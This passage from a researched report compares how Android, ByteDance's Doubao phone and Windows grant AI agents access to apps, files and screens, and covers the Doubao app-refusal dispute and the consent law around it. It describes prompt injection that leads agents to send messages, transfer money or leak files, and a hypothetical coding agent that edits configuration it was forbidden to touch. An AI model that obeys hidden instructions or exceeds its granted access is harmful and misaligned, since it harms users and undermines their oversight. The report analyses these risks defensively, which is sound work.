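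Android has since changed its prompts to appear while the app is in use, when the reason for the request is usually clearer. The 2012 figures therefore don't apply directly to a session prompt, which appears seconds after the user has asked for something.

The recent figures come from programmers. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. If users approved requests at random at that rate, the prompts would stop only about one harmful request in fourteen. If users read every request, the prompts might stop nearly all the harmful ones, and the approval rate could still be 93% because a well-behaved agent mostly asks to do things that should be approved. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, although Anthropic attributes part of it to fatigue.

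Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the coding agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That is the best argument for asking less often. Google makes a similar argument for sessions, saying that an agent that needs the same app twice shouldn't have to ask twice. A prompt for every calendar lookup would use up the user's attention before the agent gets to the message that matters. The argument is weaker on a phone than in programming, because a programmer can usually restore yesterday's code but a user can't take back a reply that Ana has already read.

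Someone who wants narrower permissions would object that the single question covers too much. "Allow Gemini to use Messages for this task?" is easy to answer, but saying yes gives the agent access to every conversation. Android is moving towards narrower choices elsewhere. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026) reported on a new contact picker that lets a user share individual contacts with an app instead of the whole address book.

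A session request could narrow permissions without adding prompts by listing functions as well as apps. For example, one screen could list "read your conversation with Ana, add an event, send Ana a reply". But the agent would have to plan its steps before asking, which is difficult when it hasn't read Ana's messages. Users would also pay less attention to a longer screen, and Felt, Ha and colleagues found that most people misunderstood even short descriptions of permissions.

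The most promising compromise is to ask the user once for broad consent to reading and reversible changes, then ask separately before anything leaves the phone, showing the actual text. Google already takes this approach to purchases, and says Gemini is designed to require confirmation for them. Sending messages should be handled the same way, at least when the agent has read something from a stranger during the task. A confirmation shown by the agent's own app is easier to build, but one shown by Android or the messaging app would still work if the agent had been misled.

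### How a March 2026 criticism has held up

Just over seven months before QPR2, Tiny Core Studios' *Google Introduces AppFunctions, Betting Android's Future on On-Device Agents* (2026) called the system's trust model underdeveloped, with no standard way to express preconditions, no transaction model for multi-step tasks, and no audit trail.

The article's example of a precondition was "only create this event if the user has confirmed the details". Android still has no standard rule of that kind. A session can require consent before the agent enters the calendar app, but it sets no condition on creating the event. Developers can turn a function off while the user is signed out, or offer it only while a certain screen is open, but these conditions depend on the state of the app, not on whether the user has confirmed the details. A developer who wants that confirmation has to build it into the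 app.

The criticism about transactions still applies almost entirely. In a database, a transaction makes several changes succeed or fail together. A session groups calls for consent, but a caller can only update the session, close it or listen for its end. The caller cannot commit or undo the whole task. If the agent creates Thursday's event and the reply to Ana then fails, the event stays in the calendar. The agent has to notice this and delete the event, which it can do only if the calendar exposes a function for deleting events.

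Android 17 has one all-or-nothing operation in this area, which registers either all of the functions an app submits together or none of them. Developers therefore don't have to handle a partly registered app, but the operation doesn't affect what an agent later does with the functions.

Tiny Core Studios was right about what users had in March as an audit trail, although Google's engineers had already written the database. Google has since described something closer to a list of which agents have used which apps than an audit trail. The list would show that an unexpected agent had used the messaging app, which is useful against a malicious caller. It would help far less if someone had misled a trusted assistant, because the user would expect to see that assistant in the list anyway.

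## Agents that operate the screen: Android's Computer Control and the Doubao phone

When an agent calls a function that an app exposes, the app's developer has at least chosen to offer it. Screen automation involves no such choice, and the app receives touch events much like those from a finger. Someone therefore has to decide whether the developer, as well as the user, should have a say in whether the agent can act in the app. A developer who can't tell that an agent is present has little chance to allow or refuse it.

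Google and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have both built screen automation into phones. ByteDance's attempt led to an open dispute with the operators of many of China's largest apps.

### How Computer Control works

Android's source code contains a screen automation framework called Computer Control. The fullest description of it is an independent analysis of the code, published under the name utzcoz after Google's announcement in February 2026. Phones may not run everything in the code.

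An agent needs the permission ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which Android gives only to apps signed with a certificate it already knows. A user can't give this permission to an assistant downloaded from a store. An agent that has it proceeds as follows:

1. The agent asks Android for a session and names the target apps.
2. Android shows a dialog with the choices "allow", "don't allow" and "always allow", unless the user chose "always allow" earlier.
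3. Android checks that the phone is unlocked and that fewer than five sessions are running. It then creates a virtual display, a second screen that the user doesn't normally see, with its own virtual touchscreen and keyboard.
4. The agent opens the target app there, takes screenshots, and taps, swipes and types.
5. The session ends when the agent closes it or crashes.

Operating an app through its screen is slow. Android waits two seconds after a tap, and three after an app opens, before signalling to the agent that the display has probably settled. An agent that waited for this signal each time would spend at least 40 seconds on an order that takes 20 taps.

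The virtual display keeps the agent off the screen the user is holding, but it doesn't isolate the user's account. The agent uses the user's own copy of the app, signed in as the user, so any order it places is real.

A switch in the code determines which apps can open during a session. In strict mode, only the apps the agent named can open on the virtual display. In the older mode, almost any app can, so an agent with a session for ordering pizza could also open a banking app. Both modes block the screens where users grant permissions, so an agent can't give itself more permissions by tapping "allow".

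Choosing "always allow" for Computer Control also seems to cover more than the app the user is asked about. According to utzcoz, Android stores the answer as a single setting for the agent, so a user who chose "always allow" while ordering groceries might see no dialog when the agent later asks to operate a different app. For exposed functions, Android stores a separate grant for each pair of caller and target app.

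### Live view, takeover and alerts

Android Developers promises that users can follow an automated task through notifications or a "live view" and take over at any point. The code lets Android do this either by copying the virtual display into a window and passing the user's touches back to that display, or by moving the app to the phone's main screen.

A user watching the live view would see a misled agent open the wrong conversation, which the agent's own progress report would not show. But most people delegate a task so that they don't have to watch it.

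Google says Gemini "is also designed to alert users before completing sensitive tasks", such as purchases. Android can't tell a tap on "pay" from any other tap, so Gemini or a separate check has to work out from the screen image that the next tap will spend money. If the model that chooses the taps also makes that judgement, an attack that misleads it about what to tap could also mislead it about whether to alert the user. Google doesn't specify in its announcement whether a separate check exists.

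The first release limited risk by supporting few devices and apps. It was a beta for Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones, and it worked only with certain food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and South Korea. Most of the sensitive steps in those apps are purchases, which the alert covers.

### Work profiles and managed phones

Android 17 doesn't let agents automate apps inside a work profile, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps and data. According to Android Developers' *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*, administrators can also turn automation off completely on phones the employer fully manages, and on the personal side of company-owned phones that staff can also use privately.

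On an employee's own phone, agents therefore cannot operate the employer's apps, but the employee still decides whether they can operate personal ones. Administrators turn automation off through an existing policy that controls whether apps can be streamed to nearby devices. This saves them from learning a new policy, but a company may not be able to allow streaming while forbidding agents.

### Whether a target app can notice or refuse

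Installing an app in a work profile protects it, but the app's developer has no comparable protection. Neither Google's announcement nor utzcoz's analysis describes a way for a target app to refuse Computer Control or be notified that a session has started. Android does notify the launcher, the app that draws the home screen, of which apps an agent is operating, so that the launcher can mark them for the user.

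An app might still detect signs of an agent, such as running on a second display with animations turned off. But people connect phones to external screens too, so an app that refused to run on any second display would block some human users.

This departs from the model that Mayrhofer and colleagues published in 2019, in which the user, the platform and the developers involved must all agree to an action. Google presents the lack of developer involvement as a benefit, because apps gain "agentic reach with zero code". That may well appeal to a pizza chain, but a bank could reasonably want to be asked before an agent operates its app.

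In practice, Google chose the apps for the preview and said it was working with a small group of developers. Other developers are safe from automation as long as Google keeps its selection small, a business decision it can change.

### The access that ZTE gave to Doubao

ByteDance started with many more apps. On 1 December 2025 it launched a preview of a phone assistant named after Doubao, its AI model and chatbot. It came on the Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE that cost 3,499 yuan (about $495). Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes an official video in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants. The assistant could operate Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo and Trip.com as well as ByteDance's own apps.

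Other Chinese phones already had agents that used Android's accessibility services, which are meant to help people with disabilities operate a phone. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a study of six such phones by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute. The assistants could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the accessibility feature off after a task, while others left it on after hailing a single taxi.

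Doubao had deeper access. ByteDance called the assistant "an operating-system-level collaboration" with phone makers in its launch post, according to IBTimes UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Unveils AI Phone Assistant* (2025). *AI手机一上线，大厂集体“掀桌子* (2025), from the Chongqing business newspaper 重庆商报, concluded that ZTE had passed its own system privileges to ByteDance. Owners signed in to the phone with a Doubao account instead of a ZTE one. *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), from the technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), explains that this access let the assistant read and operate apps in the background, whereas ordinary accessibility tools need the app in the foreground.

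ZTE could authorise all this because it controls the phone's software. It had no authority to agree on behalf of WeChat or a bank.

### The refusals of December 2025

Apps began refusing the assistant within two days. On 3 December, M153 owners found that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, logged them out when the assistant tried to use it and showed a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the assistant before continuing, as Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reported. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) also named several Alibaba apps that reportedly blocked logins, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai.

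A representative of Tencent's WeChat said the company had taken no specific action against the phone and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). This is plausible, because fraudsters also control phones with simulated taps, and a system built to catch them could also block a legitimate assistant. Sacks reports that the banks couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

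ByteDance defended Doubao by saying that it acts only on explicit user commands, according to the AI-generated digest that Caixin attaches to its article. The same digest reports that ByteDance disabled Doubao's control of WeChat. ByteDance then restricted the assistant in financial apps, competitive games, and apps that pay users rewards for activity. 杨 (2026), in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, dates the withdrawal from financial apps to 6 December, five days after the launch.

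The restrictions on games and rewards protect other people more than the phone's owner. An agent that taps faster than a person can gives its user an unfair advantage over other players, and a company that pays people to view content loses money when software views it instead.

There were also reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a source familiar with the matter denied this to the press (TechNode, *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone*, 2025). Industry contacts told Sacks that regulators were watching how the phone fared before deciding how the government might intervene.

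### ByteDance's protocol for refusing

ByteDance returned with a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on 14 September 2026, offering phone operation only as a beta feature (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*). Two days later, the Nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale with the assistant installed. ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps.

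A developer can refuse all automation or set rules for particular pages and actions. For example, an app could let the assistant search but not publish or delete anything. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026), a sympathetic magazine report, describes how ByteDance wants the rules to work. A policy module combines the agent's identity, the system's security rules, the app's declaration and the user's permission into one decision. The phone then enforces that decision where the agent would read the screen or inject a tap, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model following the rule. The phone is also meant to log each requested operation, the rule that applied and the result.

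That is more than Computer Control is known to offer developers. However, ByteDance wrote the protocol, keeps the list of refusals and supplies the agent that the rules restrict.

For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only system apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose developers had agreed. The limit also applied to existing phones, so M153 owners who were used to ordering taxis and takeaways through the assistant no longer could. From 14 October, ByteDance began gradually allowing automation, according to risk, in every app whose developer hadn't refused. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

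虎嗅网's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026), a comparison of Chinese consumer agents, shows that Alipay and WeChat made different choices for their own assistants. Both work with mini-programs, which are small apps from other businesses that run inside Alipay or WeChat.

| Assistant | If the developer does nothing | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao, December 2025 | The assistant can operate the app | Block it by technical means |
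| Doubao, 14 September to 14 October 2026 | The assistant stays out | Agree to automation |
| Doubao, after 14 October 2026 | ByteDance opens the app in stages | Refuse, fully or in part |
| Alipay's assistant, for mini-programs | The assistant can operate it through the screen | Offer functions with a defined scope |
| WeChat's assistant | The assistant stays out | Agree to take part |

央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, compares SAEP to the robots protocol, the file in which a website lists the pages that search engines shouldn't copy. Websites also resisted search engines at first, and the file became a standard that the whole industry followed. The comparison fits the procedure well, since both allow access unless the owner of the site or app opts out. But a phone assistant works inside a private account and can spend the user's money, whereas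 a search engine mostly reads public pages.

### Who refused, and why it matters

When the 30 days ended, Yicai Global counted 151 apps that had refused. GeekPark put the number at 155 after updates the same day. Tencent accounted for 66 of the 155, Alibaba for 23, the video company Kuaishou for 14 and the delivery company Meituan for 11. Together, these four companies made almost three-quarters of the refusals. The published list includes no reasons, so the main evidence about motives is which companies' apps are on it.

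Some of the refusals suggest a competitive motive. DeepSeek and Kimi, rival chatbots to Doubao whose main business isn't payments, both refused. JD.com, which handles many payments, was not on the list of apps that refused. GeekPark argues that apps that depend on people opening them and staying were more likely to refuse, while those that depend mainly on orders were more likely to wait. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest noodles skips the adverts and recommendations that fund the first kind of app.

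The refusals by Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Merchants Bank and the three state telecoms companies are harder to explain this way, because these companies sell little that a chatbot replaces. Most large state banks had not refused by then, but they had not necessarily agreed to automation, since their own fraud controls can still block a suspicious tap.

Alipay's refusal of Doubao is the hardest to explain by security alone, because Alipay's own assistant uses screen automation on mini-programs whose owners haven't built functions for it. 杨 sees a real difference, because Alipay is governing its own platform and users choose to enter the AI version, while Doubao is built into the phone's system and operates other companies' apps. Alipay also asks for separate confirmation of payments. Still, it can't easily argue that screen automation is too dangerous for anyone to use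 when it uses the technique on its own merchants.

A refusal can also affect people who aren't using the agent. From 24 September, Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* showed NaviX Ultra owners a warning about their device when they signed in, then removed them from the game and gave some of them short bans. ByteDance said that the assistant had done nothing in the game, and GeekPark reports that journalists got the same result with screen automation switched off. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but the tests suggest that the game was reacting to the phone itself rather than to anything an agent did. If so, the game blocked owners without being able to tell reliably whether an agent was in use.

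### Whether the user's consent is enough

Those who side with ByteDance hold that users may delegate anything they may do themselves. 冀 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou and reserve a window seat. If the agent also needed the airline app's permission, it would be acting unlawfully without it, even when pressing the same search button that the user may lawfully press in the same account. The rule would hurt older people booking hospital appointments and disabled people faced with a complicated screen. It would also let an app's owner decide whether a competitor's agent can exist.

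This position has support among Chinese lawyers. 闫 quotes five law scholars who all think the user's consent should be enough, but the article quotes only one side, so it can't show how common the view is. 宁 (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, reports on a seminar at Fudan University where participants reached a similar conclusion for everyday errands but accepted extra protection for payments. Li Shigang, a Fudan law professor, warned there that an exception for "major" interests would need a clear standard, because people disagree about what is major.

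The other side holds that an app has duties its user can't waive. A bank, for example, has to stop theft from an account even when the request comes from the customer's phone. GeekPark points out that nobody has settled whether the agent's maker, the app or the user pays if an agent sends money to the wrong person. A company that may have to pay has a fair claim to some control over the risk.

Messages raise a further problem because they belong to more than one person. Sacks asks what happens to bystanders whose data sits in shared chats. When an agent reads a conversation on the screen, it also reads the messages of the other person, who hasn't agreed to this. Phone owners also have reason to ask where images of their screens go. One M153 owner posted a video that appeared to show a bank balance from the phone on other devices signed in to Doubao. The video later disappeared, and it doesn't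 establish what ByteDance stored.

The delegation argument is strongest when the agent does what the user asked, but prompt injection can make it do something else. If a hidden instruction makes an agent transfer money, the user never delegated the transfer, yet the bank sees the same taps as it would for a transfer the user requested. A bank that trusts the user's agent without further checks is therefore also trusting anyone who can manipulate that agent.

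If agents identified themselves, a bank could let an agent check a balance but ask the customer to approve a transfer personally. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at the Fudan seminar, proposed dividing tasks in roughly this way, and wanted agent makers to keep full logs. But an app that can recognise agents to protect its customers could also use that ability to block competitors. The seminar's answer was to allow access by default and require a legal basis for any restriction. A court or regulator would then have to judge whether a security claim is honest.

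American law hasn't settled this either. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose browser has an agent that shops on Amazon. According to 冀, the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. The case concerned an anti-hacking law, and a finding that an agent isn't hacking doesn't oblige a shop to serve it. 刘 (2026), in *Meta和豆包手机，都在解决一个世界性难题*, reports that Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse on 20 September, while the shopping platform Shopify agreed to let Muse complete purchases in eligible shops.

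### China's rule of double consent

杨 describes Chinese security guidelines from December 2025 that require "dual authorisation" for agents that work across phones and the cloud, meaning that both the user and the app must give permission. The agent must also identify itself in a recognisable way and should work through standard interfaces. The first Doubao phone, which imitated its user's taps and didn't ask the apps for permission, fell short on all of these points.

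These industry guidelines are not law. 杨 reports stronger support for dual authorisation from the Guangzhou Internet Court, which accepted the idea when it issued an interim order on 30 April 2026 in China's first unfair competition case about an AI agent. An interim order restrains a company while a case continues, so it is weaker evidence of the law than a final judgment.

冀 argues that courts derived the double requirement from a general clause on unfair competition to resolve particular disputes between companies, and never meant it as a condition that every agent must meet. Chinese data protection statutes require the consent of the person concerned. The unfair competition law, as revised in 2025, forbids companies from obtaining a competitor's data by fraud, coercion or bypassing technical protections, but doesn't require them to ask first. It could still apply to an agent that evades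 an app's blocks.

SAEP falls between these positions. ByteDance honours a refusal, so it gives apps more than the delegation argument requires. But it treats silence as permission, and Zhang Ying, in a comparison for 虎嗅网, doubts that this counts as consent in law. 杨 objects that SAEP makes thousands of developers opt out of a system they never joined. Requiring developers to opt in has a drawback too, because small developers may never do so, and agents would then work only with the biggest apps.

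杨 reports that China began work in August 2026 on a mandatory national standard on agents, which may provide a binding answer. Until the standard arrives, app developers who want to keep Doubao out have to tell ByteDance, and they have to find their own way to recognise any other company's agent they want to keep out.

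## Windows: a registry of connectors and separate accounts for agents

Microsoft recognises an agent by giving it its own user account. Without one, an agent has all its user's powers, like any traditional desktop program, and the computer logs its actions as the user's. A separate account lets Windows treat the agent more like a second person who shares the computer.

Microsoft presented this design in November 2025, along with a way for apps to offer functions to agents. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), the launch post, describes both. An agent can call an app's functions through agent connectors, which are MCP servers registered with Windows. It can also click and type in ordinary programs in an agent workspace, a desktop separate from the user's own.

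### How an agent finds and calls a connector

Developers register connectors in the Windows on-device registry, where agents can look for tools. Windows includes some connectors of its own, such as the File Explorer connector, which finds and organises files, and the System Settings connector, which can switch the screen to dark mode.

One of Microsoft's examples is an expense claim. The user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to file it, and Copilot has to find the receipts on the computer. Copilot is the caller here, which Microsoft calls the host app because the user deals with it directly. The request goes roughly like this:

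1. Copilot asks the registry which connectors are available and chooses File Explorer's search tool.
2. Windows identifies Copilot and checks whether the administrator's policies allow the call.
3. If Copilot hasn't used this connector before, Windows asks the user for consent.
4. Windows runs the connector under an agent account. If the connector needs the user's files, Windows asks for permission to share them.
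5. A proxy, a go-between that Windows provides, carries the messages between Copilot and the connector and logs them.

Android accepts calls only from agents on its allowlist. Microsoft's published criteria cover how developers package, sign and contain their software, and its launch partners included Anthropic's Claude and the independent agent Manus. An assistant that the user downloads is therefore much more likely to qualify on Windows than on Android. Microsoft says it can revoke and block malicious agents through certificate checks and antivirus software, but someone has to detect them first. Until then, the user's consent is the main barrier to a hostile agent with a valid signature.

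Microsoft lets an organisation's administrators force agent connectors on, force them off or leave the choice to the user, which is the default. These policies apply to the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not to Pro, so a small firm that runs Pro has to rely on each employee's choices.

The registry also accepts connectors that run on a remote server. The proxy still checks and logs calls to them, but Windows can't contain the code running on that server. Administrators can turn remote connectors off separately.

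### What the separate account adds

With separate accounts, people can tell from a log whether the user's account or an agent's account deleted a file from the Documents folder. Microsoft's security goals include this under "non-repudiation", which means that people can observe an agent's actions and distinguish them from the user's. The launch post calls the agent's separate identity an Agent ID.

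The log can't show why the agent deleted the file. If an attacker prompted the deletion, the entry can still look legitimate, a problem CISA and its partners warned about for agents' logs in general.

Separate accounts also let Windows use its existing folder permissions to limit which files an agent can open. Windows has long stored these permissions by account, so that people who share a computer can keep their documents apart. According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent account has only limited access to the user's own folders. An agent can ask for six of them: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. It can also open any folder that is open to everyone with an account on the computer, such as the public folders, so any papers a family shares there are already available to the agent.

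The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, which performs tasks on local files. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced it in November 2025 for Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. The workspace is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, which Microsoft considers more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine. Because Windows treats the agent as another user, early testers could get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC" when they tried to shut down during a Copilot Actions conversation.

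By default, an agent in the workspace can open any program installed for all users. The owner can limit this by installing a program only for certain people or certain agents.

On Android, an agent that operates the screen uses the user's own copy of an app, already signed in. A Windows agent with its own account would probably find the messaging app signed out, because programs usually store sign-ins separately for each account. To have the agent reply to Ana about dinner, the user would have to sign in for it. The agent would then send its replies from the user's messaging account. Its separate Windows account helps someone investigating the computer, but Ana can't use it to tell whether the user or the agent wrote to her.

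Any Windows program can look up which user it is running as, so a target app in the workspace could detect an unfamiliar account. Apps learn less than this under Android's Computer Control. But Microsoft's announcements don't describe a standard signal that the account belongs to an agent, or a way for the app's developer to refuse use by agents.

### What a contained connector can reach

Connectors get similar isolation. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, a contained connector runs in a separate session under an agent account. It can't directly reach the user's settings, saved credentials or open windows, and it can't run programs that change the user's session. It can run programs in its own session, read and write the agent's files, and open certain user files if the user consents.

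It can also use the internet, which many useful connectors need. Once the user shares files, a hostile or misled connector therefore has private data and a way to send it out. Containment can't rule out theft, but it limits the theft to what the user shared, which is much better than losing every password saved on the computer.

A connector has to be an ordinary Windows program with a package identity, a verifiable name that ties it to its publisher, to run contained. Developers usually get this identity by packaging the program in MSIX, Microsoft's format for app packages. They can also add an identity package to a program whose files are installed elsewhere.

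The connector's manifest must include a fixed list of its tools. If Windows gives agents this list, a developer would have to publish a new version of the package to change a tool's description, which might help prevent the swap in the NSA's WhatsApp example. A dishonest developer could still write a false description in the first version.

### One file permission for all of a host's connectors

The main documented weakness is in how Windows grants access to files. A connector that needs this access declares it in its package, and Windows asks the user for permission when a host first uses that connector. But Windows grants the permission to the host, so every connector that the host uses gets it too.

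Suppose an assistant uses two connectors, a photo organiser and a weather service. The photo organiser requests access to the user's files, and the user agrees because sorting photos requires it. The weather connector can now read those files too, although its developer never requested access and the user never considered granting it. The weather connector also legitimately needs the internet to work. If its developer is dishonest, or if someone has compromised it, it can send the user's photos off the computer without another prompt.

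Developers declare particular folders, but the settings page for each agent offers a single choice for all six: always allow, ask every time or never allow. Users therefore can't use that page to share Pictures without also sharing Documents.

Microsoft documents the rule in a note to developers, but it fits badly with the company's own principle that agents' privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The rule is probably meant for convenience. Without it, someone who asks an assistant to find a document, translate it and attach it to an email would have to approve the same file for three connectors, and people stop reading prompts that appear too often.

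Windows could narrow the rule without many more prompts by sharing files only with connectors that declared a need for them. This would exclude the weather service without asking the user anything. Currently, "ask every time" gives the user more chances to refuse, but each approval still covers all the connectors in use. A cautious user could keep unfamiliar connectors in a different host, since one agent's permissions don't carry over to another, but few people are likely to realise they should.

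The pooling applies only to files. Consent to use a connector covers one host and one connector, much as Android's grants cover one caller and one target app.

### Packages that run without containment

Many developers distribute MCP servers as bundles, single files that hold the server and its manifest. Bundles without a package identity can't run in a contained environment, and Windows blocks agents that use the registry from accessing them unless someone turns on the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting.

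Microsoft provides the setting for testing. When it is on, such connectors run in the user's own session with more access and privileges, so most of the limits on a contained connector no longer apply to them. *Enable or Disable Reducing Protections for Agent Connectors in Windows 11*, a tutorial on an independent Windows forum, explains that the setting makes more connectors available and applies to everyone who uses the computer. Someone who turns it on to try a single bundle therefore also lowers protection for the computer's other users.

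Connectors with a package identity stay contained even then. Microsoft tells developers whose connector has to work in the user's session to deploy it without a package. A connector that controls the user's open windows can't work in containment, so its developer has a reason to avoid the safer format and ask users to reduce their protections. Microsoft says this arrangement applies to the current preview, so it may change.

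### Microsoft's warnings and the change to file consent

Microsoft warns on its support page of "cross-prompt injection", its name for prompt injection through documents or an app's interface. It says these attacks could steal data or install malware. It also warns that models sometimes hallucinate, and recommends that people understand the security implications before they turn an agent on.

The agent features are off by default. Only an administrator can turn them on, and this turns them on for every user of the computer, including people who may never have seen the warning.

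In the first preview, from 17 November 2025, Windows gave agents read and write access to all six folders whenever the setting was on, and users could limit this access only by turning the setting off. That was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's stated goal that users approve all requests for their data. By 5 December, newer preview builds asked for consent by default and let users choose separately for each agent.

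Microsoft probably released the workspace before the consent prompts were ready, rather than adding them in response to public criticism. Many Windows users disliked the direction Microsoft was taking, but the company had promised mandatory consent in its launch post on 18 November, one day after the rollout began, and gave no sign that it was answering critics.

The criticism had clearer effects elsewhere. In March 2026, Windows Central reported that Microsoft was cutting back AI across Windows 11 because of complaints about bloat, and would make the remaining features optional. TechSpot also reported that many users felt strongly against AI. On 20 March, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft, published a "commitment to Windows quality", according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026). Microsoft also disabled a new taskbar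 feature to "incorporate feedback", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*.

These complaints were mostly about AI appearing where people hadn't asked for it, and had little to do with whether one file permission should cover several connectors. Making a feature optional would address this criticism, but the feature could still share too much once someone turned it on.

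### Origin's look inside the registry

Microsoft documents how to build a connector but gives little detail on how Windows enforces its rules. In March 2026, researchers at Origin worked out some of the missing detail by reverse engineering the preview (studying the finished software to learn how it operates). Origin's *ODR* (2026) is named after Microsoft's abbreviation for the on-device registry.

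Windows examines the program making the request, including its signing certificate and package details, and refuses some general-purpose programs as clients. These checks are stronger evidence of the client's identity than the unverified name in an ordinary MCP request. Windows then checks the policies for the connector and the client before it considers the user's consent.

Windows stores each consent decision in a database, recording the user, client and connector it applies to. If the user has chosen "always allow", later requests go through without another prompt. Decisions about files have separate entries. The only kind that Origin found covered the known folders as a group, which matches the single choice on the settings page. Only Windows' own system account can open the database, so an agent running with the user's privileges can't simply edit it to give itself permission.

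Origin also found about two dozen types of log event, for actions such as calling a tool, registering one or listing the available connectors. Another event records the outcome of a consent check, with the client and connector involved. Android's access history, at least in its 2025 form, doesn't record which function an agent used, so Windows seems to give investigators more information. How much more depends on whether the Windows entries include a tool's inputs, which Origin doesn't establish.

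Origin concluded that the system was "still very much in its infancy" but already had a rich set of features and more than enough logging. Its analysis mentions no reply from Microsoft. The analysis describes how the parts fit together and isn't a full security audit, so it is good evidence that the checks exist but weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

### What Microsoft had released by late 2026

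The registry reached Insiders in the Dev and Beta channels with build 26220.7344, as Winaero's *Windows 11 Build 26220.7344 (Dev/Beta) Introduces Model Context Protocol* reported. Wider release was slow. When Arrieta Dominguez (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum in March why the registry's command-line tool was missing from a PC, a moderator said it was available only in Insider builds. Microsoft's overview of the registry still carries a notice that the product is pre-release.

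By then Microsoft was putting its effort into Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that restricts what an agent or its tools can reach. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC in June, and Microsoft made it generally available in October, explaining that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". The developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations a task needs, and Windows enforces the list whatever the model outputs.

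Microsoft's example is a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but not edit that configuration. If it tries to edit the configuration because that seems the quickest way to finish, MXC should block the attempt.

MXC offers different degrees of isolation. Process isolation is quick and runs the agent's code in the user's environment, with limits on file and network access. GitHub's command-line coding agent uses it. Session isolation, like the agent workspace, gives the agent a separate account, with an identity to which Windows attributes all its activity. The version Microsoft announced in June supported only non-interactive sessions, so it couldn't replace the workspace for an agent that has to click through an app. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) notes that Microsoft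 also plans to use very small virtual machines, which would be harder to escape from.

MXC could address both weaknesses of contained connectors. A policy can restrict network destinations, so a weather tool could reach only its forecast provider. Developers can also contain individual tools instead of the whole agent, so the photo organiser could open files that the weather tool can't. But the developer or an administrator has to write those policies, and a home user depends on the developer to write them well. Like Android's checks, MXC can't distinguish a reply the user wanted from one produced by a hidden instruction.

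| Component | Latest published status |
|---|---|
| On-device registry and agent connectors | Preview since November 2025, still labelled pre-release |
| Agent workspace, agent accounts and Copilot Actions | Preview for Insiders since November 2025, off by default |
| "Ask Copilot" on the taskbar | Disabled in 2026 |
| Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent a PC in the cloud | Generally available by June 2026 |
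| MXC | Generally available since October 2026 |
| Separate identities for local agents through Entra, Microsoft's identity service | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Central management of MXC for organisations | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |

The last row matters most to companies. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that policies for managing MXC through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, were still to come. Microsoft also used the future tense for Copilot, saying it "will be able to" act on a PC with the user's permission.

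In late November 2026, Microsoft's web page for agent developers, *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, promoted MXC and didn't mention the registry, connectors or workspace. An older version of the page, *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, had led with all three. Microsoft may be setting them aside, but the newer page didn't announce their withdrawal, and the technical documentation is still online.

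The newer page also describes a looser way to tell agents and people apart. A coding agent runs in the user's own session, and Windows can tag the processes it starts so that logs attribute them to the agent. This is easier for programmers, who want an agent to work directly on their files. But a separate account limits which files an agent can access by default, while a tagged agent is limited only if someone has put it in a container and written a sensible policy for it.

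## Apple's App Intents: actions run through the system

Windows has to tell agents apart because several companies' agents can call the same connector. Apple mostly avoids this problem on the iPhone because other companies' apps can expose functions, but only Apple's software runs them.

Apple calls these exposed functions App Intents and introduced them with iOS 16 in 2022. Cassinelli's *App Intents Is The Engine Behind Some of the Most Delightful Experiences* quotes an Apple engineer who names Siri, Shortcuts, Spotlight and widgets as features that rely on App Intents.

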